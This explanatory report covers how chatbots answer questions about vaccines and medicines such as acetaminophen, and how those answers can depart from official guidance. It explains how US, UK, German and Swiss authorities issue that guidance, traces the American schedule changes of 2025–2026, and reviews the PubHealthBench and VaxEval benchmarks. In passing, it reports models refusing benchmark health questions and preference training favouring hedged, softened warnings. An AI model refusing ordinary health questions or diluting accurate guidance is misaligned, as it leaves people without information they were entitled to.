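# How chatbots answer questions about vaccines and everyday medicines, and where they depart from official health guidance

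## How official health advice is issued and how a chatbot forms an answer

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that writes replies to questions typed in ordinary language. People ask chatbots health questions, including whether to vaccinate a baby and whether a common painkiller is safe. Public bodies with authority over health or medicines already issue official guidance on many of the same questions, in vaccination schedules, product labels and drug safety notices.

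A chatbot's answer diverges from official guidance when it differs, in content or strength, from the guidance in force for the user on that date. Place and date matter because an answer that agrees with German guidance may contradict Swiss guidance, and one that was right in June may be out of date in July. A divergence is not always an error, since official guidance also reflects cost and a country's goals for its health service, and can lag behind research. Anyone judging an answer therefore has to check separately whether it matches the guidance, whether it matches the scientific evidence, and whether it expresses the right degree of certainty.

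### Who decides what

A drug regulator decides whether a company may sell a vaccine, and for what use. A public-health authority then decides who should get it and at what age, usually on the advice of a committee of outside experts.

| | Regulator | Expert committee | Who turns the advice into policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) | Director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
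| United Kingdom | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI) | Health ministers |
| Germany | European Medicines Agency (EMA) for the whole EU, with the Paul Ehrlich Institute | Standing Committee on Vaccination (STIKO) | Health authorities of the federal states |
| Switzerland | Swissmedic | Federal Vaccination Commission | Federal Office of Public Health |

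Shareen Doak, a deputy director at the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, told the House of Lords Childhood Vaccinations Committee in June 2026 that the agency approves clinical trials, assesses a vaccine's safety, quality and effectiveness before licensing it, tests every batch independently of the manufacturer, and keeps collecting reports of side effects afterwards (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). Approval means the regulator judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use, not that any particular child should have the product.

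Wei Shen Lim, who chairs the JCVI, told the same hearing that in making that further judgment his committee weighs the burden of the disease, the qualities of the vaccine, and whether the vaccine is worth its cost to the country. Ministers make the final decisions (JCVI, 2026), and the National Health Service (NHS) puts them into practice. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) publishes the details for clinicians in a handbook known as the Green Book. The term "UK guidance" is a slight simplification, because according to the *JCVI members applicant information pack*, the committee must advise the health secretary and Welsh ministers but may, and need not, advise ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

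In the United States, ACIP votes on vaccine recommendations and the CDC director decides whether to adopt them. The director or the health secretary can also reject a recommendation, alter it or make a different one, according to *ACIP, CDC, and Insurance Coverage of Vaccines in the United States* by the health-policy organisation KFF. No statute requires the CDC to publish a childhood schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026). Yet much American law depends on it. Most private insurers must cover a vaccine without charge once the director has adopted an ACIP recommendation for routine use, and some states use the recommendations to determine which vaccines a pharmacist may give.

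German advice works in a similar way. According to the Robert Koch Institute's *Standing Committee on Vaccination (STIKO)*, STIKO's recommendations are not legally binding. But the federal states base their public recommendations on them and guarantee compensation for injuries from the vaccinations they publicly recommend. The Robert Koch Institute's *Recommendations of the Standing Committee on Vaccination (STIKO)* (2026) also form the basis on which a joint national committee decides what statutory health insurance pays for. Most of a vaccination schedule's practical force comes from legal and financial links like these. A chatbot's answer has no such links, so a parent who follows one that departs from the schedule may find that the insurer does not pay.

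Medical societies also issue professional guidance but have no regulatory power. The American Academy of Pediatrics, a society of children's doctors, is the most prominent American example, and AAP (2026) describes its process for recommending vaccines. The distinction between a society's guidance and the government's matters to parents mainly when the two disagree, as they have in the United States. Medical societies there published separate childhood vaccine schedules after the federal government revised its own in January 2026. A court suspended the federal revision in March.

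### Approval, recommendation, warning, letter

A vaccine can be approved for use without being officially recommended. PCV20 protects against 20 types of pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The MHRA approved it for children in 2024, but by June 2026 the JCVI had still not recommended it for British infants. Lim told the Childhood Vaccinations Committee that children carry the bacterium in their throats and pass it to adults, so a vaccine that reduces carriage in children also protects their grandparents. PCV20 may reduce carriage by a different amount from the current vaccine. The JCVI therefore has to model the children's and adults' programmes together before it can judge cost, and changing one or two assumptions can take weeks.

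A vaccine can be approved without being recommended, but it can also be recommended for a use that has not been approved. In Switzerland, the Federal Office of Public Health's *Plan de vaccination suisse 2026* (2026) recommends PCV20 for adults aged 18 to 64 at higher risk of pneumococcal disease, although Swissmedic has approved it for adults only from age 65. A chatbot reply that treats approval and recommendation as equivalent will mislead somebody in each country. The Federal Office of Public Health's *Referenzdokument Prophylaktische Impfungen* (2026) makes both approval and recommendation, with a few exceptions, conditions for cover under basic insurance.

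Recommendations also come in grades, and the CDC has used three. A universal recommendation covers everyone of a given age who has no medical reason to avoid the vaccine, and a risk-based one covers only people in greater danger from the disease. Under "shared clinical decisionmaking", the doctor and the parent decide case by case. Under the Swiss plan, doctors should recommend basic vaccinations, which serve both public and individual health, to all their patients. Complementary vaccinations are mainly meant to protect the individual. The plan also has a level for people at special risk and another for vaccinations that carry no recommendation.

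The regulator is also responsible for warnings. A label warning is part of the official product information. In the United States the most serious warnings appear in a box, although Marks and Weiss (2010), in *Boxed Warnings and Other FDA Communication Tools*, stress that the FDA has many other ways to communicate risk. One is the safety letter, which a manufacturer or the agency sends to doctors, pharmacists and other professionals when important information changes. The FDA's *Dear Health Care Provider Letters* (2014) covers letters that warn of serious new hazards, announce other important changes such as a new dose, or correct misleading advertising. The European equivalent is called a "direct healthcare professional communication" (EMA, *Direct healthcare professional communication*), and the UK uses the same term.

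Safety letters are written to notify professionals of a change, while the label is the lasting reference. The FDA also addresses patients directly through its *Drug Safety Communications*. Over-the-counter medicines, which are sold without a prescription, have no equivalent of the vaccination schedule. Official guidance on these products, such as ibuprofen and paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), consists largely of the label and the safety notices.

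The FDA asks that safety letters keep vague terms such as "rare" out of the subject line and give the degree of risk in the opening paragraphs if reliable figures exist. No such rule applies to chatbot replies unless the chatbot's maker sets one.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a parent in England asks a chatbot whether their baby should have the meningitis B vaccine. Several stages produce the reply, and any of them can make it differ from official guidance.

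The core of the chatbot is a language model, a very large set of numbers that a company sets through training. In the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text from websites, books and other sources, and software repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. This training stores statistical patterns in the model, not documents it could consult. The training data contains nothing from after a date called the training cut-off.

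The meningitis B vaccine is an example of this. The UK introduced it for infants in 2015, with the first two doses at 8 and 16 weeks. The programme then shifted the peak of the disease from five or six months of age to between one and three months, and many babies fell ill before their second dose. That dose moved to 12 weeks from 1 July 2025, according to the official training slides *Changes to the routine childhood immunisation programme in 2025 and 2026* (2025). The training data of a model with an earlier cut-off does not include the new schedule. A somewhat later cut-off only partly solves the problem, because the data still includes ten years of leaflets and forum posts giving 16 weeks. The same problem can arise when pages from one large country outnumber those from the user's own.

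The company next trains the model on human ratings. Workers compare alternative replies to the same prompt, and the company makes the kind they prefer more likely. Makers also use other AI models as raters. This stage strongly influences the chatbot's tone. It can encourage hedges (words that weaken a claim or a warning, such as "may" or "some studies suggest") and disclaimers (statements that the chatbot is not a doctor or that the reply is not medical advice). A rater without medical training may well prefer a soothing, balanced reply to a blunt and correct one. If so, the model can repeat what the official guidance says but with less force.

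The maker's instructions come third. The company places this text ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It may include today's date and rules about sensitive subjects. An instruction to refer medical questions to a professional can change the answer from "yes, at 8 and 12 weeks" to "talk to your doctor". If neither the instructions nor the question identifies the country, the model has no sure basis for choosing the British schedule over another.

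Many chatbots can also search for documents before they reply, which is called retrieval. This is attractive for health questions because the guidance keeps changing. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) describes how retrieval works with a collection of UK public health guidance. Software cuts the documents into passages and ranks them by how closely they match the question in meaning, keywords or both. It then gives the model the highest-ranked passages along with the question, without changing the model itself.

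Retrieval can fail if the chatbot doesn't run a search, if the right passage ranks too low to be included, or if the model's reply departs from the passage it received. Feldman and colleagues used a closed collection of official documents, a much easier setting than the open web, where a search can just as easily turn up an old leaflet, another country's vaccine schedule or an article about a political dispute.

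Finally, the model generates the reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness in the choice of words, so two parents who type the same question can receive different answers. A short reply also has to omit some details, and exceptions are the easiest to leave out.

Suppose our parent reads in a chatbot's reply that the second dose is due at 16 weeks. That date could come from old training text or from an old leaflet found by a search, and the reply alone doesn't show which. A study that only rates finished replies can count such divergences from official guidance but cannot explain them. To explain them, researchers have to change one stage of the process and keep the others fixed.

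### Agreement with guidance, agreement with evidence

Concordance is the share of answers that agree with a named piece of guidance. If 80 of 100 replies agree with the British schedule, concordance with that schedule is 80%. The figure means little without the name and date of the guidance. A chatbot that always gave 16 weeks for the second meningitis B dose would have scored 100% on that point on 30 June 2025 and 0% the next day, when the British schedule changed.

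An answer is accurate if it agrees with the best available scientific evidence. Accurate answers often match official advice, because expert committees read that evidence, but the two can differ. Rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children, is an example. Before vaccination, the disease was about as common in Denmark as in Finland, Norway and Sweden. Those three countries recommend the vaccine for all infants, largely because it keeps children out of hospital, but Denmark does not. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Danish programme exists to prevent death and lasting harm, and that rotavirus put over a thousand Danish children in hospital each year but killed only about one every five years.

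The Danes did not dispute that the vaccine works, but they had different aims for a vaccination programme. Evidence can show how many hospital stays a vaccine prevents, but it cannot by itself show how many are enough to justify a national programme. Accuracy therefore applies to the factual claims in an answer, while the "should" in the parent's question always involves a value judgement as well.

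The following invented replies, all about rotavirus vaccine, show the four possible combinations.

| | Matches the evidence | Conflicts with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the guidance | To a parent in Germany: "Yes, all babies should have it, starting at six weeks. It prevents most severe cases." | To a parent in Denmark: "It is not in the national programme, because the vaccine does not work." |
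| Differs from the guidance | To a parent in Denmark: "Yes, it is a routine vaccine for every baby here. It prevents most hospital stays for rotavirus." | To a parent in Germany: "No, skip it. It puts more babies in hospital than it keeps out." |

The medical claim in the right-hand column is false by a wide margin. The vaccine can cause a rare bowel obstruction, but according to estimates collected by the Congressional Research Service, it prevents between 128 and 1,142 rotavirus hospital stays for each hospital stay it causes. A study that scored only the recommendation would still pass the reply in the top right and fail the one in the bottom left, whose medical claim is sound.

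Divergences themselves take a handful of common forms, and a single reply can combine several.

- The answer is outdated. Since 1 January 2026 the UK has offered young children a combined vaccine that adds chickenpox to measles, mumps and rubella, according to *Vaccine update* (2025), an official newsletter. A reply that chickenpox vaccine is not part of the British routine was correct until the day before.
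- The answer fits another country. Children have their two routine measles doses at 9 and 12 months in Switzerland, at 11 and 15 months in Germany, and at 12 and 18 months under the new British schedule.
- The answer is too general. Three doses of the main combination vaccine are right for most German babies, but STIKO wants a premature baby to have four. Rotavirus vaccine has an upper age limit, and a reply that leaves it out could cost a child the chance of vaccination.
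- The answer is contrary on the merits. Here the reply contradicts the current guidance for the right country because it rests on a different view of the benefits and risks. The different view may be better or worse supported than the official one.
- The content is the same but the wording is weaker or stronger. Estimates of the bowel obstruction risk range from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 vaccinated American infants. "May cause a dangerous blockage" is true, and would be equally true of a risk of 1 in 20.

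Differences in strength are the hardest to score because the same words can be faithful to one recommendation and too weak for another. "Discuss it with your doctor" is a hedge when the guidance is that every baby should have the vaccine, but it nearly matches the guidance when the recommendation is shared clinical decision-making. Neither concordance nor accuracy measures calibration, which is how well the confidence of a set of answers matches how often they are right.

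## Where official vaccine and medicine advice changed or split in 2025 and 2026

From 1995 to 2024, American parents could expect the same vaccine advice from the government and their pediatrician. Each year the CDC agreed on its childhood schedule with the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) and the American Academy of Family Physicians, and both endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anyone comparing chatbot answers with US guidance in those years could use that one schedule.

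That changed after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary on 13 February 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026) counts the revisions from that date.

### COVID-19 and hepatitis B in 2025

At the start of 2025 the CDC recommended COVID-19 vaccination for everyone aged six months or older. On 27 May Kennedy directed the CDC to stop recommending the vaccine for healthy children and pregnant women. The schedule the CDC published a few days later was milder than his announcement. It put healthy children under shared clinical decision-making, so parents could still choose the vaccine after talking to a doctor, and gave no recommendation for pregnancy.

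In June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, the committee that advises the CDC, and appointed replacements. The new committee voted in September to extend shared decision-making on COVID-19 vaccination to adults. The CDC adopted that advice on 6 October, along with a preference for giving toddlers the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection, according to *CDC Acts on Presidential Memorandum to Update Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026), from Kennedy's Department of Health and Human Services. The FDA had narrowed its approvals in August, licensing that season's COVID-19 vaccines only for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with a health condition that put them at higher risk.

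The advice on hepatitis B vaccine changed next, in December. The virus attacks the liver, and an infected mother can pass it to her baby at birth. The CDC had long recommended a first dose for every newborn, partly to protect babies whose mothers' infections had gone unnoticed. ACIP voted to leave the birth dose to parents and doctors when the mother has tested negative, and suggested that those who decline it wait until the baby is at least two months old. The CDC adopted the change on 16 December. It still recommended the birth dose for babies whose mothers were infected or had not had their infection status confirmed. A chatbot reply that "the CDC no longer recommends hepatitis B vaccine at birth" would have been wrong, even in December, for the babies most at risk.

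### The January 2026 schedule

On 5 December 2025 President Donald Trump told HHS and the CDC to compare the American childhood vaccine schedule with those of "peer, developed countries" and to adopt any better practice they found. One month later the CDC's acting director approved a new schedule that federal officials had written without ACIP. The Congressional Research Service found no earlier case of a president directing changes to the schedule.

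| Vaccine | January 2025 schedule | January 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | All children from six months | Shared decision |
| Hepatitis B at birth | All newborns | Shared decision if the mother tests negative |
| Rotavirus | All infants | Shared decision |
| Influenza | All children from six months | Shared decision |
| Hepatitis A | All children | High-risk children; shared decision for others |
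| Meningitis ACWY | All adolescents | High-risk children; shared decision for others |
| RSV (a virus that causes serious chest infections in babies) | All infants whose mothers were not vaccinated, plus a second dose for some at high risk | The same infants, under the label "high-risk" |
| HPV (a virus that can cause cervical cancer) | Two or three doses | One dose |

News reports usually described this as a cut from 17 to 11 in the vaccines recommended for all children. Those numbers match a count of diseases that excludes COVID-19, whose recommendation had already changed. The Congressional Research Service instead counts vaccines, with the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine as one entry, and reports that universal recommendations fell from 14 to seven. A chatbot could correctly give either pair of figures if it makes clear what it is counting. The revision removed no vaccine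 from the schedule, and it relabeled the RSV entry without changing which babies should be protected.

The officials behind the revision mainly argued that other rich countries recommend fewer vaccines for everyone, that giving families more say might restore public trust in health advice, which has fallen, and that the safety evidence has gaps, including a shortage of placebo-controlled trials. The evidence does have some gaps, since reviewers have found too little to settle whether certain vaccines cause certain rare harms, and few researchers have studied the schedule as a whole. But the Congressional Research Service found almost nothing in the officials' assessment about American health care, and no evidence that weaker recommendations raise trust or uptake. It also cites an analysis of vaccines licensed between 2010 and 2020, in which 95% of the main efficacy trials had a control group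 that received a placebo or another vaccine. Giving some children only a placebo is often unethical when an effective vaccine already exists.

Many people also misunderstand the term "shared decision-making." In surveys cited by the same report, nearly half of respondents thought it meant they could choose whether to consult a health professional at all. A chatbot that repeats the official term without explaining it may mislead a parent even if its answer matches the guidance.

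### What the court left in force

The AAP and other medical groups went to court to challenge the May 2025 directive, Kennedy's replacement of ACIP's members, three votes by the new committee and the January schedule, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026). The three votes concerned COVID-19 vaccines, hepatitis B vaccines and thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in some flu vaccines.

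On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy, of the federal district court in Massachusetts, suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 committee members and the votes they had taken. He concluded that Kennedy had probably broken a law that requires advisory panels to be balanced. He ruled on procedure and did not decide whether a healthy child needs a flu vaccine.

His order returned the schedule to its May 2025 version, but Kennedy's COVID-19 directive came on May 27, so it is unclear from the date alone whether that version includes it. The American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) reports that the order also overturned the directive. If so, the CDC's universal COVID-19 vaccine recommendation for children is back, even though the FDA's August 2025 approvals left out healthy children. A parent asking whether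 a healthy four-year-old should have the vaccine could then find different answers in the schedule and on the product label.

The administration appealed only the block on the 13 appointees, according to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026). That could explain why the Congressional Research Service recorded an appeal on 29 April, while *Trump executive order directs CDC to ‘realign’ childhood vaccine recommendations*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, stated that HHS had not appealed the ruling on the schedule. At the hearing on 6 October, the appeal judges questioned how Murphy had justified the block on the appointees. A win for the government would not by itself revive the January schedule, but it would let Kennedy rebuild ACIP, which had not met since the ruling. The new members could then vote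 for a similar schedule through the usual process.

Trump has also issued two executive orders that are easy to mistake for new schedules. On 29 May he called the January assessment a "guiding resource" and told the CDC and ACIP to update the schedule as far as the law allows. On 10 August he announced what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delivers Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) presents as new childhood recommendations. The August order contains no complete dosing schedule and changes no school-entry rules, according to Patient Care Online (2026). It gave an HHS task force until 8 November to present plans, including for separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, reported that the order did not immediately replace the CDC schedule. KFF likewise expected no immediate or sweeping effect in *The White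 House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026).

Based on the court record at the October hearing, the January 2025 column of the table is the federal guidance in force, though there is doubt about COVID-19, as described above. A model whose training data ends in February 2026 would have learned the other column. Specialists have also had trouble keeping up. *The unharmonious 2026 child and adolescent immunization schedule* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2026) needed an addendum on 4 September to cover five developments since the manuscript was submitted.

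### The pediatricians' schedule and the states

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) has published its own immunization schedule since 2025, and twelve other medical and health groups endorsed the 2026 version. The AAP's *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026) describes the schedule to parents as the product of a continuing review of the latest data on each vaccine.

Now that the January revision is suspended, the AAP and the CDC agree again on most vaccines. The COVID-19 vaccine is an exception. In August 2025 the AAP recommended it for all children aged six to 23 months, and for older children who are at higher risk or whose parents want it. This is narrower than the CDC's advice if the CDC's universal recommendation has returned.

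An AAP schedule is professional guidance, but a state can make it official by adopting it. By 20 January 2026, 27 states and Washington, DC, had announced plans to follow the AAP, according to the Congressional Research Service. CIDRAP later counted at least 23 states plus Washington, DC. Other states planned to adopt parts of the CDC revision, and some legislators proposed making health providers follow it. A federal judge in California has allowed a coalition of states to proceed with its challenge to the January cuts, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

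A chatbot may therefore need its user's state, as well as country, to give the official advice that applies. For many vaccines, the differences between states have no practical effect while the court's order stands. If the order no longer stands or ACIP votes again, parents in neighboring states could get different official advice on rotavirus or flu vaccines.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

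On 19 November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines, which had said that vaccines do not cause autism. The new text calls that statement "not an evidence-based claim" on the grounds that studies have not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed at the top with an asterisk, and the footnote says it was kept because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. A chatbot that retrieves the page could therefore quote the CDC in support of either statement.

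The page was not among the actions that the medical groups challenged in court, so the March ruling did not restore the old wording.

Researchers have studied MMR far more closely than most other vaccines. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid et al., 2019) reports that, in a cohort of 657,461 Danish children, vaccinated children were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). No study can rule out an effect, however small, but results like this make a substantial effect very unlikely. The Congressional Research Service notes that independent reviews have rejected a causal link.

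Some other infant vaccines have fewer direct studies, which is the strongest part of the CDC's case. But a lack of studies on one vaccine is not evidence that it does harm, and broader research is reassuring. *Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Childhood* (Andersson and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 1.2 million Danish children and found no increase in autism with greater exposure to aluminium, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response to several vaccines.

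The CDC's statement that "studies have not ruled it out" is literally true, but readers will take it to mean that the question is open, when the evidence on MMR points firmly against a link. A chatbot that repeats this statement agrees with official American guidance but gives parents the wrong idea of the evidence. The answer "no, decades of research have found no link" is more accurate, although it departs from the CDC page.

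### Acetaminophen in pregnancy

At the White House on 22 September 2025, Trump linked autism to the use of acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy. He urged pregnant women to "fight like hell" not to take Tylenol, the best-known American brand, unless they had a very high fever.

The FDA's letter to clinicians that day was far more cautious. Marty Makary, the agency's commissioner, wrote that many studies had described an association with autism but others contradicted them, and that "a causal relationship has not been established". He asked clinicians to consider minimising use for routine low-grade fevers. He also reminded them that acetaminophen is the safest over-the-counter choice for pain and fever in pregnancy, since aspirin and ibuprofen have known harmful effects on the fetus.

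The FDA, not the president, regulates medicines, so its letter is the official guidance. A chatbot that tells a pregnant woman never to take acetaminophen agrees with Trump's remarks but departs from that guidance, and its advice may do harm if she takes ibuprofen instead.

Other authorities did not change their advice. The MHRA said the same day that acetaminophen (paracetamol) remains safe in pregnancy and that there is no evidence it causes autism. A day later, the EMA confirmed that pregnant women in the EU can use it when needed, at the lowest effective dose and frequency. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, a professional society, defended the medicine and called the suggestion that it causes autism irresponsible. All of these bodies, including the FDA, accept acetaminophen for pregnant women who need it, but they differ on how much weight to give an unproven risk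 when a fever is mild.

The current wording of the American label is less certain. The FDA announced in September 2025 that it had begun the process of changing the label, but later reports conflict, and one from March 2026 stated that no change had been made. American over-the-counter medicines already carry a general instruction to ask a health professional before use in pregnancy. The letter is the firmer standard for judging a chatbot's answer because its date and wording are not in dispute.

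Scientists disagree mostly about how to separate the effects of acetaminophen from those of the conditions it treats. Pregnant women take it for fever, infection, migraine and other pain, and some of those conditions, or the genes behind them, may be related to a child's development. Comparing children whose mothers took it with children whose mothers did not mixes these effects together.

*Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism, ADHD, and Intellectual Disability* (Ahlqvist and colleagues, 2024) used Swedish records on nearly 2.5 million children. Across the whole group, children exposed to acetaminophen before birth had a 5% higher rate of autism diagnosis than other children. By age ten, about 1.53% of exposed children had a diagnosis, compared with 1.33% of the others. The study then compared siblings, who share a mother, a home and about half their genes, in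 families where the mother had used acetaminophen in one pregnancy but not in another. The association disappeared in this comparison. The exposed siblings' rate was 0.98 times that of the unexposed siblings, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. The results for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) were similar.

Prada and colleagues (2025) reached the other view in *Evaluation of the evidence on acetaminophen use and neurodevelopmental disorders using the Navigation Guide methodology*. They reviewed 46 studies of autism, ADHD and related conditions, 27 of which reported a positive association, and judged the evidence consistent with a link. They advised cautious, time-limited use, not a ban. They graded the quality of the studies but did not pool the results into one estimate. The number of positive studies is weak evidence here, because studies with the same confounding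 will share the same error.

Only 7.5% of the Swedish mothers had a record of use, far below what surveys in many countries find, so some siblings classed as unexposed had probably been exposed. Such errors pull a result towards zero, and more strongly in sibling comparisons than in the general comparison. The null result does not prove that heavy use over many weeks is harmless. Still, *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment* (D'Antonio and colleagues, 2026) pooled the sibling studies and again found no increase in autism or ADHD. Overall, the evidence favours no effect, or one too small to matter much beside the risks of an untreated high fever.

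### Ordinary differences between countries

National advice also differs where the science is not in dispute. Denmark, for example, decided against routine rotavirus vaccination, while the United States had different numbers and priorities. Before 2006, rotavirus put 55,000 to 70,000 young American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 60, according to the Congressional Research Service. Analysts estimated that vaccinating all the children born in one year would prevent 44,000 hospital stays and 13 deaths over five years, and ACIP recommended the vaccine for every infant.

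The UK has never offered every newborn a hepatitis B dose. British babies get the vaccine in a combined injection from eight weeks, and only those at higher risk, mainly babies of infected mothers, get a dose at birth. The infection is uncommon in the UK, and midwives offer testing to all pregnant women. American committees had preferred a universal birth dose to protect babies when testing misses a mother's infection. The American advice of December 2025 looks much like British practice, but whether it would be as safe depends on how reliably American hospitals test mothers and act on the results.

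The UK vaccinates all babies against meningitis B, while the United States reserves the vaccine for people at higher risk and for adolescents who choose it with their doctor. The UK's decision depended on cost. In 2014 the JCVI judged that the vaccine was worth buying only at a low price, which the government then had to negotiate.

### One official answer or several

Some questions have the same official answer almost everywhere. Health authorities in the United States, the UK, Germany and Switzerland all recommend measles vaccine for young children, although they set different ages for the doses. They also accept paracetamol in pregnancy when a woman needs it. Researchers can score a chatbot's answers to such questions without first deciding whose guidance to use.

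Official advice on the rotavirus, newborn hepatitis B and meningitis B vaccines depends on the country. In the United States, advice on the first two also depends on the date, so chatbot replies written in February and April 2026 had to match different schedules.

Questions about the COVID-19 vaccine for a healthy American child are hard to answer because the court order, the FDA's approvals and a state's own policy may conflict at the same time. To answer honestly, a chatbot has to name the body whose advice it reports. On whether vaccines cause autism, the CDC disagrees with the wider scientific consensus, which the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee reaffirmed in December 2025, so an answer cannot fully agree with both.

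## Question sets built from official guidance

When a question has one official answer in a given country on a given date, researchers can put it to many chatbots and count the matches. A benchmark does this on a large scale, with a fixed set of questions and an agreed way of scoring the answers. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) built one, PubHealthBench, from its own guidance, and a team based mainly in Hong Kong built another, VaxEval, which covers only vaccines. Both teams call their scores "accuracy", but the right answers come largely from official advice, so the scores are closer to measures of concordance with that advice.

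### Turning guidance into questions

*LLMs in public health part 2* (Harris) describes four steps for building a question set: cut the documents into passages, keep the relevant ones, have a language model write questions about each, and have a model check the results. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. The team collected 1,150 documents from the UK government's website and cut them at their headings into 20,488 passages. A language model picked out the passages that contained a recommendation, and the team dropped the very long ones, which left 7,946.

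Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, then wrote two questions per passage, each with one right answer and six wrong ones. The team instructed it to make the wrong answers plausible enough to test an expert and to include all the necessary context in the question. This produced 15,666 usable questions. A related model rejected about 1,200 of them as possibly faulty, and the team also removed questions about withdrawn guidance and evened out the mix of web pages and PDFs. The finished set has 8,090 questions from 687 documents, and 7,929 of them form the main test.

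Human experts checked 800 of the questions and judged about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, usually because one of the "wrong" options was as good as the official answer. A model that knows the guidance would still pick the official answer about half the time in such cases, so the team put the highest realistic score at about 97%. For comparison, five people without specialist training in public health answered 600 of the questions and got 88% right. They could use a search engine but no AI tools, and the team advised them to spend about two minutes on each.

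### Scores with and without the options

Harris and colleagues published results for 24 models in May 2025, none of which could search the web. In the multiple-choice prompt, they told the model that it was an expert at a public health agency and that the question concerned UKHSA guidance as of 8 January 2025. Guessing would score about 14%.

GPT-4.5 scored highest on the full test, at 92.5%. It scored 93.0% on the questions about vaccination and vaccine-preventable diseases, and 96.1% on guidance written for the general public. Most other models also did better on public guidance than on guidance for clinicians, which is mildly reassuring because the public is less able to spot a mistake.

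About 31% of the questions came from documents the agency had revised at least partly in 2024, after the training cut-off of many of the models. A revision can be as small as a corrected sentence, and the team did not separate the questions whose answers had changed, so the high scores may not mean that the models coped well with recent changes.

The team then put 760 of the expert-reviewed questions to the models again without the options, and scores fell sharply.

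| Model (results published May 2025) | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 92% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% |
| o3-mini | 88% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 61% |
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 41% |
| Phi-4 14B | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 19% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, tie on multiple choice but are 42 points apart in free text. They tie partly because the team counted refusals as wrong answers. Without its refusals, GPT-4o would have scored 92% on multiple choice. Recognising the right answer in a list is also easier than producing it. Feldman and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing the options cut models' accuracy by 39% on average and people's by 22%. The models in that experiment also scored slightly above chance when they saw the options without the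 question.

The free-text scores probably exaggerate the gap, though. Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged each reply against the official answer, the source passage and five related passages. A reply failed if it left out a key detail or added one that none of those passages contained. A reply could therefore fail because of an extra sentence that was true and useful. This rule suits an agency that wants its advice repeated exactly, but most readers would be less strict.

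The AI judge, GPT-4o mini, may also be less accurate on real replies than it was in testing. It was over 99% accurate on 10,517 test replies, but the team had made these by inserting a known right or wrong option into a template. Real replies mix several claims and are harder to grade. When Feldman and colleagues later had two experts rate 100 free-text answers, the experts agreed only moderately on whether the facts matched the guidance (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A different AI judge barely agreed with either expert on that point.

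Some of the free-text answers were wrong under any scoring rule. Harris and colleagues read a sample of o1's replies that contradicted the guidance and found that most of the problems concerned timing. One question was about when people who had received the meningitis C vaccine at age ten or over should have the MenACWY vaccine, which covers three more types of the bacterium. Under the official guidance, any interval is acceptable, but o1 replied that they should ordinarily wait at least 12 months and cited a chapter of the Green Book. A teenager who followed that advice could go a year without protection against the other three types. For scabies outbreaks in care homes, o1 advised four weeks of heightened surveillance instead of the recommended 12.

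More recently, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on the same 7,929 multiple-choice questions. The average score, published in May 2026, was 83.1%, higher than on any other test with fixed right answers in their collection. Many of the models are very small, so the average does not show whether the best models now beat GPT-4.5. If the ceiling is near 97%, they have little room to do so.

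### Vaccine questions in three languages

PubHealthBench covers one country's advice in one language. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, June 2026) presents VaxEval, a set of 1,886 questions about 14 vaccines, with 1,340 in English, 250 in Spanish and 296 in Chinese.

For the English set, GPT-4 turned question-and-answer pairs from health organisations, including the CDC and the World Health Organization, into 918 multiple-choice questions after checks by a public health expert. Another 422 English questions came from questionnaires that researchers had used to test people's knowledge of vaccines. The Spanish and Chinese questions came only from health authorities and are not translations of the English ones.

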